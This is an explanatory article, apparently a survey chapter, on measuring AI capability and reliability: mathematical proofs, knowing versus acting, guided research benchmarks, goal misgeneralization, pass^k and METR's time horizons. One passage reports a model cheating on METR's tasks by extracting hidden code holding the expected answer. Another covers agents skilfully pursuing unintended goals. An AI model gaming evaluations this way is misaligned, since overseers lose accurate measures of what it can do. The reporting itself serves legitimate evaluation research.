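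Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, suggests that AI proofs may differ in how much they rely on existing ideas. He told Hindustan Times in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that OpenAI's model used many ideas people "had toyed with" when it proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, in October. At first glance, he thought the full proof used different ideas.

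The Riemann proof is also weaker evidence than FrontierMath Erdős of what a model can do alone. Alpöge says that he directed the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his grasp of some of the mathematics. Choosing the approach may have been a large part of the difficulty, even if it took little of the work.

### Research questions that no program can grade

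Researchers can also test models on questions they have answered but not published. In First Proof, mathematicians contribute problems from their own work whose short proofs have never appeared online. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems, and thirty experts refereed the 39 submissions without knowing who had written them. For seven of the ten problems, at least one submission received a passing grade. The proofs were in ordinary language, so models can do some research mathematics without writing it in Lean.

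Results outside mathematics are less encouraging. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers about AI. The agents did all the engineering competently, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two papers are a small sample, and the original authors may have preferred their own approaches.

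In biology, the dispute is over how much of the work the model did. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*). If so, part of the answer may have reached the model through its prompt, and the discovery could be new to science even though the model's task was not very novel. To measure Claude's contribution, one would need to know exactly what the group had already found.

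### Why mathematics may favour models

When software can check proofs, pass@k matters more to a mathematician than success on the first attempt. If Astra's chance of solving problem 548 really is one in three per attempt, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 98% of the time, and the failures would cost only money. A biologist, however, might need weeks in a laboratory to test each idea, and a failed experiment may not show whether the idea or the procedure was wrong.

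Checking also helps during an attempt, because Lean rejects an invalid step as soon as the model submits it, and the model can correct the mistake before building on it. This should limit the compounding errors that Ross and Bagnell described, and may be why a model can produce a valid proof millions of lines long without being reliable at every step. Developers can use the same checks as rewards in reinforcement learning, which gives models far more practice at proofs than at tasks where an expert has to judge the result.

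An open problem also comes with a precise statement that someone else chose. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas (intermediate results) is often much harder than proving them. A model that solves a famous problem probably has to find many such statements itself, so these proofs require some of that skill. But the model always knows the goal and can test whether it has reached it. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents also had to decide what would count as a convincing answer, and they had no program to detect their errors.

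*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, from Timothy Lee's newsletter Understanding AI, suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The couple may change their minds, a supplier may not reply, and nobody can repeat the day and keep the best result, even though the planning requires no new discoveries.

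## Tests that separate what a model knows from what it does

A model may plan a wedding badly because it lacks knowledge about weddings, or because it chooses the wrong actions despite having that knowledge. A single grade for the finished wedding would not distinguish these causes, so some researchers score knowledge and choice of actions separately, ideally in the same model and on the same task.

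### Scoring knowledge

The logarithmic score rewards honest probabilities, so it can measure how much a model knows about uncertain events. Suppose three models forecast whether the 8.15 train will be on time on each of ten mornings, and it is on time on eight of them. One model always gives a 50% probability that the train will be on time, another 80% and the third 99%. The score for each morning is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and any other forecast scores below 0.

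| Probability of "on time" | Eight punctual mornings | Two late mornings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5.55 | −1.39 | −6.93 |
| 80% | −1.79 | −3.22 | −5.00 |
| 99% | −0.08 | −9.21 | −9.29 |

The 99% model scored worse than the 50% model, whose forecasts carried no information. If the grader had only counted how often each model gave the right outcome the higher probability, the 80% and 99% models would have tied at eight out of ten. Scoring confidence matters in unfamiliar situations because a model may remain as confident during a strike as it was in an ordinary week. A researcher can detect this by comparing the model's scores for the two periods.

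Chatbots usually give answers without probabilities, so the testing company Artificial Analysis uses a coarser rule in AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions about business, law, health, software and other fields. The net score is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, on a scale from −100 to 100, and declining to answer leaves the score unchanged. A model with probability p of being right gains p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average by answering, so it should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

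In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score (percentage right minus percentage wrong) of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 got the most answers right (68%), so its net score implies that it got about 22% wrong, which is more than two thirds of the questions it failed to answer correctly. Carbon gave wrong answers to only 11% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, which implies that it got about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong. Although Fable knew more of the facts, Carbon was much better at recognising when it didn't know one.

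When the test came out in November 2025, the best score was 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Models have probably improved by more than the difference between the two scores, because Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Leaked questions are unlikely to explain the gains, because average scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points across 86 models.

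A model cannot deduce most of these facts, so a right answer usually means it saw the fact in training. The test is more relevant to novel situations when the model lacks the fact and has to decide whether to guess.

### Scoring steering

Suppose the booking assistant gets 90 out of 100 travellers to their destinations on time. On a quiet day, they might have done just as well by buying the first ticket on the list. On a strike day, 40 out of 100 could be excellent if the first ticket would have worked for only ten. The outcome depends on both the assistant's skill and how easy the day was. To isolate the skill, researchers have to compare the outcome with what a simple baseline policy, such as always buying the first ticket, would achieve from the same start under the same conditions.

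*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) compares what a model knows with what it does in a simulated business. The model manages an electronics importer's stock for 26 weeks. It can't directly observe six changing conditions, including demand, port congestion and the state of a canal. It sees only imperfect signs of them, such as how long ships are waiting at the port. At normal rates, sea freight costs $4 or $6 a unit, depending on the route, and takes at least three weeks, while air freight costs $15 a unit and takes one week. Each unit of demand the importer can't meet costs $20. Every week the model places an order and must write down its reasons.

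The simulation fixes all disruptions in advance, so every policy can face exactly the same 26 weeks. The baseline policy ignores the warning signs and orders enough each week to bring the stock, including goods in transit, up to about 93 units. A much stronger reference program sees the same signs as the model. It uses them to calculate the probabilities of the hidden conditions, simulates about 200 possible futures and chooses the cheapest action. The model's score is:

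skill = (baseline's cost − model's cost) / (baseline's cost − reference program's cost)

In one scenario, the baseline cost $9,101, the reference program $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Claude's skill was therefore 562 / 2,169, or 0.26. A negative score means the model did worse than the baseline.

To measure knowledge, Deb and Krishnan had another language model read the written reasons and record which problems each model had identified.

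| Model | Problems identified | Average skill | Scenarios in which it beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

The models identified problems about equally well but differed greatly in what they did next. After correctly diagnosing a two-week canal closure, DeepSeek locked in freight rates for four weeks, paid for air freight and ordered another 80 units, although it already had 117 in transit and demand was about 20 a week. In another scenario, Claude noticed that the port was congested but stopped ordering because 104 units were on their way, even though those units were stuck behind the same congestion.

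Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mainly at acting, not at working out what is happening. But a model can identify port congestion without being able to estimate how long it will last. The reference program has the true probabilities for how long it lasts, while the models get only a description in words, so some of the gap between the program and the models may be due to missing knowledge. Missing knowledge can't easily explain why two models did worse on average than a rule that ignores every warning sign. The results for individual scenarios are less certain, because each model played each scenario only once.

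### Stating the right strategy and doing something else

In a simpler game, researchers can calculate the best action and check whether the model has worked it out before acting. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's 27-billion-weight Gemma2 a set of buttons with different average rewards. The model had 50 presses to collect as much reward as it could, so it had to balance pressing the best button so far against trying the others.

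A standard strategy, called the upper confidence bound, adds a bonus to each button's average payout. The bonus shrinks as the player presses that button more often. Suppose the red button has paid 0.5 on average over 20 presses and the blue button 0.1 over four. In a common version of the strategy, the bonuses are about 0.56 and 1.26, so blue has the higher total and the player should press it. The player should try any button it has never pressed before pressing either of these.

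The researchers told the model to write out this strategy, calculate the values and act on them. Its calculations pointed to the right button 87% of the time. Even then, it chose that button in only 21% of cases, and in 58% it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives 64% for the second figure.)

The model's main weakness was that it explored too little. In games with ten buttons, it tried only 65% of the buttons on average. When the researchers made it try every button at the start, it did almost as well as the standard strategy. Exploring too little would be a serious weakness in games like those in ARC-AGI-3, where a player has to try things to learn the rules. Reinforcement learning helped somewhat, and adding a reward for pressing new buttons raised the share that a model tried from 50% to 70%.

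Gemma2 dates from 2024 and is not a reasoning model. *PaperGuide* (2026) repeated a version of the test with three buttons, but used Qwen2.5-7B, which is similarly old and much smaller. That model reasoned correctly in only 13.7% of steps, and acted on its reasoning in 41.6% of those steps. Pressing buttons at random would have been right a third of the time, so the model had trouble both reasoning correctly and acting on its correct reasoning.

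Newer work suggests that reasoning can close the gap between knowing and acting on some tasks. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) examined whether models recognised that a task required an outside tool, and whether they then used one. In the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, cases of knowing without acting exceeded cases of acting without knowing by 42.58 percentage points, compared with 1.96 points in the reasoning version.

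However, what a model notices while reasoning does not always affect its answer. *RPCBench* (2026) gave seven models recommendation requests based on a faulty premise. When a model identified the fault while reasoning, its final answer left it out 26.9% of the time.

A smaller gap between knowing and doing is not always an improvement. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested decisions about cancer care and found that models had the relevant knowledge but failed to commit to a decision in 3.1% to 9.1% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap because it committed more readily, often to the wrong action.

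These gaps may have several causes. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) proposes that models struggle to act at random even when they know that the best policy involves chance. That could matter in a game like poker, but it doesn't explain why Gemma2 ignored a calculation that usually favored one button. For tasks like this, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends having the model write its strategy as a program for a computer to run. This works well if the strategy can be written as a program, but it is much less useful for tasks such as negotiating with a caterer.

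### Defining a concept and applying it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues looked for a similar gap in models' understanding of concepts. An exam can test people with a few questions because people tend to misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write faulty haikus. A teacher who hears the right definition can therefore be fairly confident that the student can use it. But if a model can define a haiku correctly and still not recognise one, its definition is not good evidence that it understands the concept.

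*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to decide whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example that met certain conditions, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one.

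Models that had given the right definition still got about 28% of the first kind of task wrong and 40% of each of the others. The paper reports 0.55 for the first kind because it doubles the error rate so that guessing scores 1. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme.

The researchers also had models produce examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked them in a separate query which was which. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, so it wasn't just applying a wrong but consistent idea of the concept. The reasoning model o3-mini contradicted itself less than 2% of the time. However, consistency didn't guarantee correct use. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself less often than the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3, but got 52% of the editing tasks wrong compared with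 V3's 36%.

The LessWrong post *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper* objects in reply that people also memorise definitions they cannot apply, and that the paper has no human scores for comparison. The post's author still doubts that people would fail as often as the models did. But a student might define a Shakespearean sonnet perfectly and be unable to write one, so some of the 40% failure rate for producing examples may only reflect the difficulty of the task. The examples of bias came from 40 Reddit posts labelled by experts, and some of the labels may be debatable.

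*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (July 2026) found a related problem when it tested models on definitions that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one other model rejected. Sometimes a reasoning model identified the flaw and accepted the definition anyway. The test did not replicate the potemkin study, because the models didn't have to apply the concepts.

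### Research with less and less guidance

On a long project, a model may know the right method but be unable to carry it out, or it may follow a method well but be unable to choose one. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these abilities in *ASI-Bench*, using 60 research projects in 11 scientific fields. Each project has four versions, which give different levels of guidance but have the same objective, data, required results and scoring.

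In one project, the agent receives measurements of a changing two-dimensional pattern and must predict its later state. With full guidance, it gets the equation behind the pattern and a step-by-step numerical procedure. At the next level, it is told only the general type of equation and which methods are suitable. At the third level, it gets only the objective and the data. The last level adds distractions, such as irrelevant theories and chatter about sport.

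A low score at a single level could mean the agent chose a bad method or carried out a good one badly. If the same agent does well when given the full procedure, it can execute that procedure, so a drop in score without the guidance shows that it has trouble working out what to do. The table gives average scores out of 100 for 18 combinations of model and harness, and for the two highest-scoring ones.

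| Guidance | Average | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 50.9 | 71.8 | 72.3 |
| Method only | 29.1 | 49.6 | 45.8 |
| Objective and data only | 26.6 | 51.6 | 40.7 |
| Objective and data, with distractions | 27.0 | 50.4 | 42.4 |

The average score fell by about 24 points between full guidance and none. Most of that drop, 21.8 points, occurred while the agents were still told which method to use. Removing the method as well, so that the agents had to choose one themselves, lowered the average by only another 2.5 points. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly higher without it, though the difference is within the variation between runs. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is turning a method into a complete working procedure.

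Part of the first drop may occur because agents in the pattern project lose an important fact about the system as well as the instructions. The full guidance states the equation, but agents at the next level have to discover it. The second drop may be small partly because the project ideas came from scientific sources, some of which the models could have seen in training. A model that recognises a problem may not need to be told the method.

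Even with full instructions, the average agent earned only about half of the available credit, so execution was a major weakness too. Agents given only the method used 59% more tokens than those given the full procedure, while agents with no guidance used 25% more. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a prescribed method limits an agent's options but still leaves it to reconstruct the missing details. These results are from August 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

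### Skill aimed at the wrong goal

An agent may also fail because it skilfully pursues a goal its developers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) demonstrated this with agents trained on varied computer-generated games. In one game, the agent had to reach a coin that was always at the far end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still crossed unfamiliar levels skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

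The success rate alone can't show whether a failing agent has lost its skill. Suppose two agents each get the coin in 20 out of 100 new levels. In the other 80, one agent falls into pits and the other runs safely to the far end. Both score 20%, but the second has kept its ability to cross levels.

To tell the two agents apart, researchers can record where the failed attempts end. They can also change the layout and the coin's position separately. If they return the coin to the end of equally unfamiliar levels, the first agent should still fail, while the second should nearly always succeed. The second agent might be heading for the end wall or just moving right, so researchers could also test it on mirrored levels, where the end is on the left. An agent that pressed keys at random would sometimes reach the end too, so researchers should credit an agent with pursuing a goal only if it reaches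 that goal more often than a random agent does.

Langosco and colleagues found that more varied training can help the agent learn which of two goals earns the reward, but a little variety may not be enough. If the coin is somewhere other than the end in only 1% of training levels, an agent that always runs to the end loses at most 1% of the average reward, so training does little to change its behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that concentrates on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. The agent may lose the entire reward on the rare levels with a displaced coin, so this kind of training gives them more weight. In simple grid worlds, such methods were more robust than training on random variations.

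*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if an agent plans with a mistaken measure of success, a better understanding of the world could make it more effective at reaching the wrong outcome.

Models may also sometimes fail to act on what they know because they are pursuing a different goal. A model that knows the right cancer treatment but won't commit to it may be putting caution first. In the stock simulation, the two models with the highest costs were among the least likely to run out of stock after they had identified a problem. They may have been bad at weighing costs, or they may have been trying to keep the shelves full at almost any price. Researchers could test this by cutting the penalty for a missed unit from $20 to $2 and telling the models. A model trying to minimise costs would then have no reason to pay $15 to fly in a unit. If a model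 kept doing so, and could correctly calculate when asked that it was losing money, it would probably be pursuing a different goal.

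## Repeated and longer trials as measures of reliability

Two models can have the same success rate but fail in different ways. Suppose each completes 90% of a railway's booking requests. One has a 10% chance of failing on any request. The other always fails on the same tenth of the requests, perhaps those that include a bicycle, and always completes the rest. A tester can tell the two apart only by giving them the same requests several times. Longer tasks also test reliability, because they give a model more chances to fail.

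### Succeeding on every attempt

If a model has probability p of completing a task on each independent attempt, the chance that it succeeds on all k attempts is pᵏ. Pass^k is the average of pᵏ over all the tasks in a test. For a model that fails at random on 10% of attempts at every task, pass^5 is 0.9⁵, or 59%. For a model that always completes 90% of the tasks and never completes the other 10%, it is 0.9 × 1⁵ + 0.1 × 0⁵, or 90%. Pass@k, which requires only one success in k attempts, ranks the two models in the opposite order.

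| | Fails at random | Always fails the same tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on one attempt | 90% | 90% |
| Succeeds on all five (pass^5) | 59% | 90% |
| Succeeds at least once in five (pass@5) | 99.999% | 90% |

The railway might prefer the second model, because its staff would soon learn to handle bicycles themselves. But asking that model again would not help a traveller with a bicycle, whereas asking the first model again would nearly always work.

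*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k with a test of customer-service agents for an online shop and an airline. The agent talks to a customer simulated by GPT-4 and must follow the company's written policy while changing records in a database. A program then compares the final database with the only one the task allows. Every repeat has the same request and starting records, but the conversation varies because both models choose their words partly at random.

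OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but only about 25% on all eight attempts. The second figure would have been about 2% (0.61⁸) if GPT-4o had had the same chance of success on every task, and 61% if it had failed exactly the same tasks each time. Both figures would result, for example, if it always completed a quarter of the tasks and completed each of the others a little under half the time.

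Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k from repeated runs in the same way as pass@k, but count only the groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeds. If six of eight attempts succeed, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain no failure, so the estimate for pass^2 is 54%.

Researchers still use pass^k. *CAST* (2026), which describes a way to train tool-using agents, applies it to τ-bench and to a version with more varied customers. *SEATauBench* (2026), a version of τ-bench in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by the success rate on one attempt. For five attempts, this ratio is 0.66 for the model that fails at random and 1 for the other. A model that always completed the same tenth of tasks and no others would also get 1, so the ratio means little without the success rate.

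In November 2026, OpenAI said GPT-6.2 Astra had answered 62.5% of the questions in AA-AnalystAgent correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). In this test, from Artificial Analysis, a model has to find and combine figures from real spreadsheets and reports, for example to calculate how much California's Medicaid programme spends on medical transport. The model's average success rate on one attempt was therefore between 62.5%, if it always got the other questions wrong, and about 91%, if it had the same chance on every question. Asking again would be useless in the first case, but in the second an analyst could catch most mistakes by asking twice and comparing the answers.

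These tests repeat the same task under the same conditions. Pass^k therefore measures how much a model's own variation lowers its reliability, but not how the model would perform if conditions changed, as in a rail strike.

### Consistency, robustness and predictability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured a wider set of properties drawn from safety engineering in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing and work with files, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. They left out the other 24 because earlier research had found errors in them; a task with a wrong answer key can look like one that the model always fails.

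To measure consistency, the researchers ran each task five times. If a model succeeds on a share p of the attempts, its outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². This is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The booking model that fails at random would have a consistency of 0.64, and the one that always fails on bicycles would have 1. Five runs make models look somewhat more consistent than they are. A model with an even chance of success would score 0.2 on average, not 0. The researchers also compared the agent's actions, their order, and how much computing it used.

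Robustness is the share of an agent's usual success rate that remains when conditions change. An agent that normally completes 80% of tasks, but 60% when its tools sometimes fail, has a robustness of 0.75. To measure it, the researchers reworded the instructions, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed details such as date formats and the names of database fields.

To measure predictability, they asked each agent after every task how confident it was that it had succeeded. Calibration measures whether tasks with a stated confidence of 80% succeed about 80% of the time. Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident about its successes than its failures. An agent that completes 90% of its tasks and always states a confidence of 90% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which results to check. The overall predictability score is 1 minus the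 average squared difference between confidence and result, with success as 1 and failure as 0. This agent would score 0.91, while one that stated 100% for every success and 0% for every failure would score 1.

The researchers average these three dimensions into one reliability score. They report a fourth dimension, safety, separately because a rare disaster would barely change the average.

Reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, although accuracy improved substantially. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action but in a different order from run to run. They handled broken tools and changed formats well, but several did noticeably worse when an instruction was reworded. Calibration improved in recent models, but discrimination improved only on τ-bench. Smaller models were often at least as consistent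 as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

Progress in consistency may look slow partly because of how it is scored. An agent that used to fail a task every time and now completes it half the time is more useful, but its consistency on that task has fallen from 1 to 0. The effect reverses as success rates approach 100%. An agent that completes 95% of its attempts has an average consistency of at least 0.81, however its failures are distributed. Reliability could therefore improve quickly once models master a test, even if developers don't target it. The study can't show whether this has begun, because its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, came out before GPT-6 Astra.

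The changes in conditions were also mild. Renaming a database field doesn't change the solution, so a high robustness score doesn't mean that an agent could cope with new rules or an unfamiliar kind of task.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, relates reliability to the length of a task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced its measure, the time horizon. METR hires professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it lacks reliable times, it relies on estimates. It then has an AI agent attempt each task in six independent runs, and fits a curve to the agent's success rate:

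success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes people, h is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and β determines how steeply the curve falls. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. For an agent with h = 2 hours and β = 1, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes, and the predicted success rate is 33% for four-hour tasks and 20% for eight-hour tasks.

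A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The human times come from skilled people who are new to the project, and someone who already knew it would usually be faster.

A model with a 50% success rate can succeed every time on some tasks and never on others. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and sometimes completed the rest. If it completed the last group half the time, its pass^6 (the chance of succeeding in all six attempts) on tasks of this length would be about 34%, compared with under 2% (0.5⁶) if it had a 50% chance on every task.

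Other models show the same pattern. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs had the same outcome in every run, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría's finding that the task length at which agents have a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four was, on average, a little under half of the ordinary 50% horizon. It would have been less than a fifth of that horizon if β were 1 and all tasks of a given length had the same chance of success.

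### The latest values and the limits of the tasks

Models have improved so fast that METR has struggled to keep its tasks hard enough. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger suite, which according to Zhao has 228 tasks, up from 170. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

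Cheating made another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, hard to measure. In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. A model that finds the answer this way may be very capable, but it has not shown that it can do the task.

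METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In the original 2025 study, it doubled about every seven months.

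The update also added more open-ended tasks, on which the models did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

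The tasks behind the main curve are probably new to the models in their details but familiar in kind. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Some are private, so models are less likely to have seen the solutions. But a program can check the results, so developers can produce many similar tasks for reinforcement learning. Longer tasks also aren't necessarily more novel, since routine work might take a person a week and something unprecedented might take only a minute to understand.

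METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work because they are self-contained and have precise criteria for success. Kwa and colleagues found that agents struggled in messier environments, especially where they got no clear feedback or had to look for relevant information without being told to. METR later found that agents did substantially worse when it judged the whole of their work instead of relying on automatic tests.

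OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The 50% horizon for this work was therefore below four hours, less than a tenth of a 40-hour week. Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

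Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such figures that METR's horizons badly overstate what agents can do in real work, and that the gap is growing. The two organisations' results aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's researchers know their own projects in a way that METR's contractors don't, and the organisations estimate human times differently. The success rate on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks has also risen quickly, from 13% in March to 35% in October. But Naam is right that a horizon measured on clean tasks can't simply be applied to messy ones.

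### A constant risk of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why agents fail more often on longer tasks. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, measured in human time, its success rate falls like the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample:

success rate = 2^(−t / h)

The 50% horizon h is then the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of two hours completes 71% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, because the agent has to get through both halves. This would happen if a task consisted of many steps, each with its own risk of failure, and the agent could not recover from failing any of them.

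The model makes testable predictions. At an 80% success rate, t = h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.322h, so the 80% horizon should be about 32% of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about 15% of it and the 99% horizon about 1.5%. An agent with a two-hour half-life would be 99% reliable only on tasks shorter than two minutes.

The ratios Kwa and colleagues estimated were somewhat below the prediction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about 25%, and in general the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. Ord considered 25% close enough, given the noise in the data. The discrepancy was much larger for Claude Opus 4.5. METR initially estimated its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, a ratio of about 9%. If the risk of failure had been constant, the 80% horizon would have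 been 93 minutes, and the success rate on 27-minute tasks would have been 94%.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. He had seen an analysis that replaced the constant risk with one that can rise or fall during a task:

success rate = exp(−(t / s)^k)

Here s sets the overall length of task the agent can manage. The risk is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. The best estimates of k for AI agents were around 0.6, and all were significantly below 1. For people, k was about 0.37, so their success rate falls more slowly than the agents' does on very long tasks.

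A declining risk is plausible, since an agent may make its worst mistakes at the start, when it chooses an approach. But with k = 0.6, the 80% horizon would be about 15% of the 50% horizon, or 44 minutes for Opus 4.5. The measured ratio would require a k of about 0.48. Ord expected an unusually low k for this model and was puzzled to find that the estimate was similar to those for other agents.

Some of the discrepancy could be noise. The data for any one model are limited, and the 80% horizon comes from a curve fitted to the whole suite rather than from 27-minute tasks alone. METR has since changed its suite and corrected a mistake in the fitting, so these are no longer its current estimates.

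### Tasks of the same length but different difficulty

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can also make the risk appear to decline, as Ord mentioned in a footnote to his original paper. An agent's risk of failure may be constant within each task but higher in some tasks than in others. The agent tends to fail the hard tasks early, so the long tasks it completes are mostly easy ones.

Suppose that 16% of tasks of every length are impossible for an agent, and that on the rest it has a constant risk of failure with a half-life of H. Its success rate on tasks of length t is then 0.84 × 2^(−t / H). This falls to 80% at t = 0.070H and to 50% at t = 0.748H, so the 80% horizon is 9.4% of the 50% horizon, very close to the ratio for Opus 4.5. The agent would have no 99% horizon, because it would fail 16% of even the shortest tasks. Real tasks surely don't divide this neatly, but the example shows that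 a short 80% horizon may reflect a minority of tasks that the agent can't do rather than a general tendency to fail after half an hour.

Zhao proves that the success curve alone can't distinguish this from a risk that declines within each task. A curve that looks like declining risk could even come from tasks in which the risk rises. Repeated runs provide more information. If an agent's risk is constant, succeeding twice at the same two-hour task is exactly as hard as succeeding once at a four-hour task of the same kind. If the risk declines, the two fresh attempts are harder than the four-hour task, because the agent goes through the risky early period twice. If the risk rises, they are easier, because the agent never reaches the riskier later hours.

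Both attempts are at the same task and so equally difficult, which means the comparison works even when tasks differ. If S(t) is the chance of succeeding in one attempt at a task of length t, the chance of succeeding in both is S(2^(1/k) × t).

Zhao applied this to METR's data and found no convincing case of a declining risk. In the older data, the results were evidence against it for all five models with horizons of at least 100 minutes. One of these was Claude Opus 4.5, so declining risk is a poor explanation for its short 80% horizon, and a mixture of difficulties is a better one. Zhao compared runs from different batches to reduce the chance that a shared technical fault had affected both attempts. In the newer data, only five such models had enough of these runs, and the result held for three of them. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but only tasks that METR had timed with people, the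 result held for none of ten models.

The method assumes that long tasks are like short ones that continue for longer, with the same mixture of difficulties. Zhao acknowledges that METR's data can't confirm this. The apparent rise in risk could also occur because a task that takes people twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent. The evidence against a declining risk is therefore suggestive, and the evidence for a rising risk is weaker.

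Nobody knows how long a task current agents can complete 99% of the time. According to Ord, this length, the 99% horizon, is a twentieth as long under the model with k as under METR's curve, and the data don't clearly favour either. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

### Long tasks with the plan supplied

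Researchers can test directly whether the risk changes by observing the same task at many lengths. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested standard and reasoning models on an artificial task. They supplied both the knowledge and the plan, so the model only had to execute the plan for a long time. A test of this kind could give a model a price list and a sequence of 1,000 items, and have it keep a running total. Any failure would then be a failure of execution.

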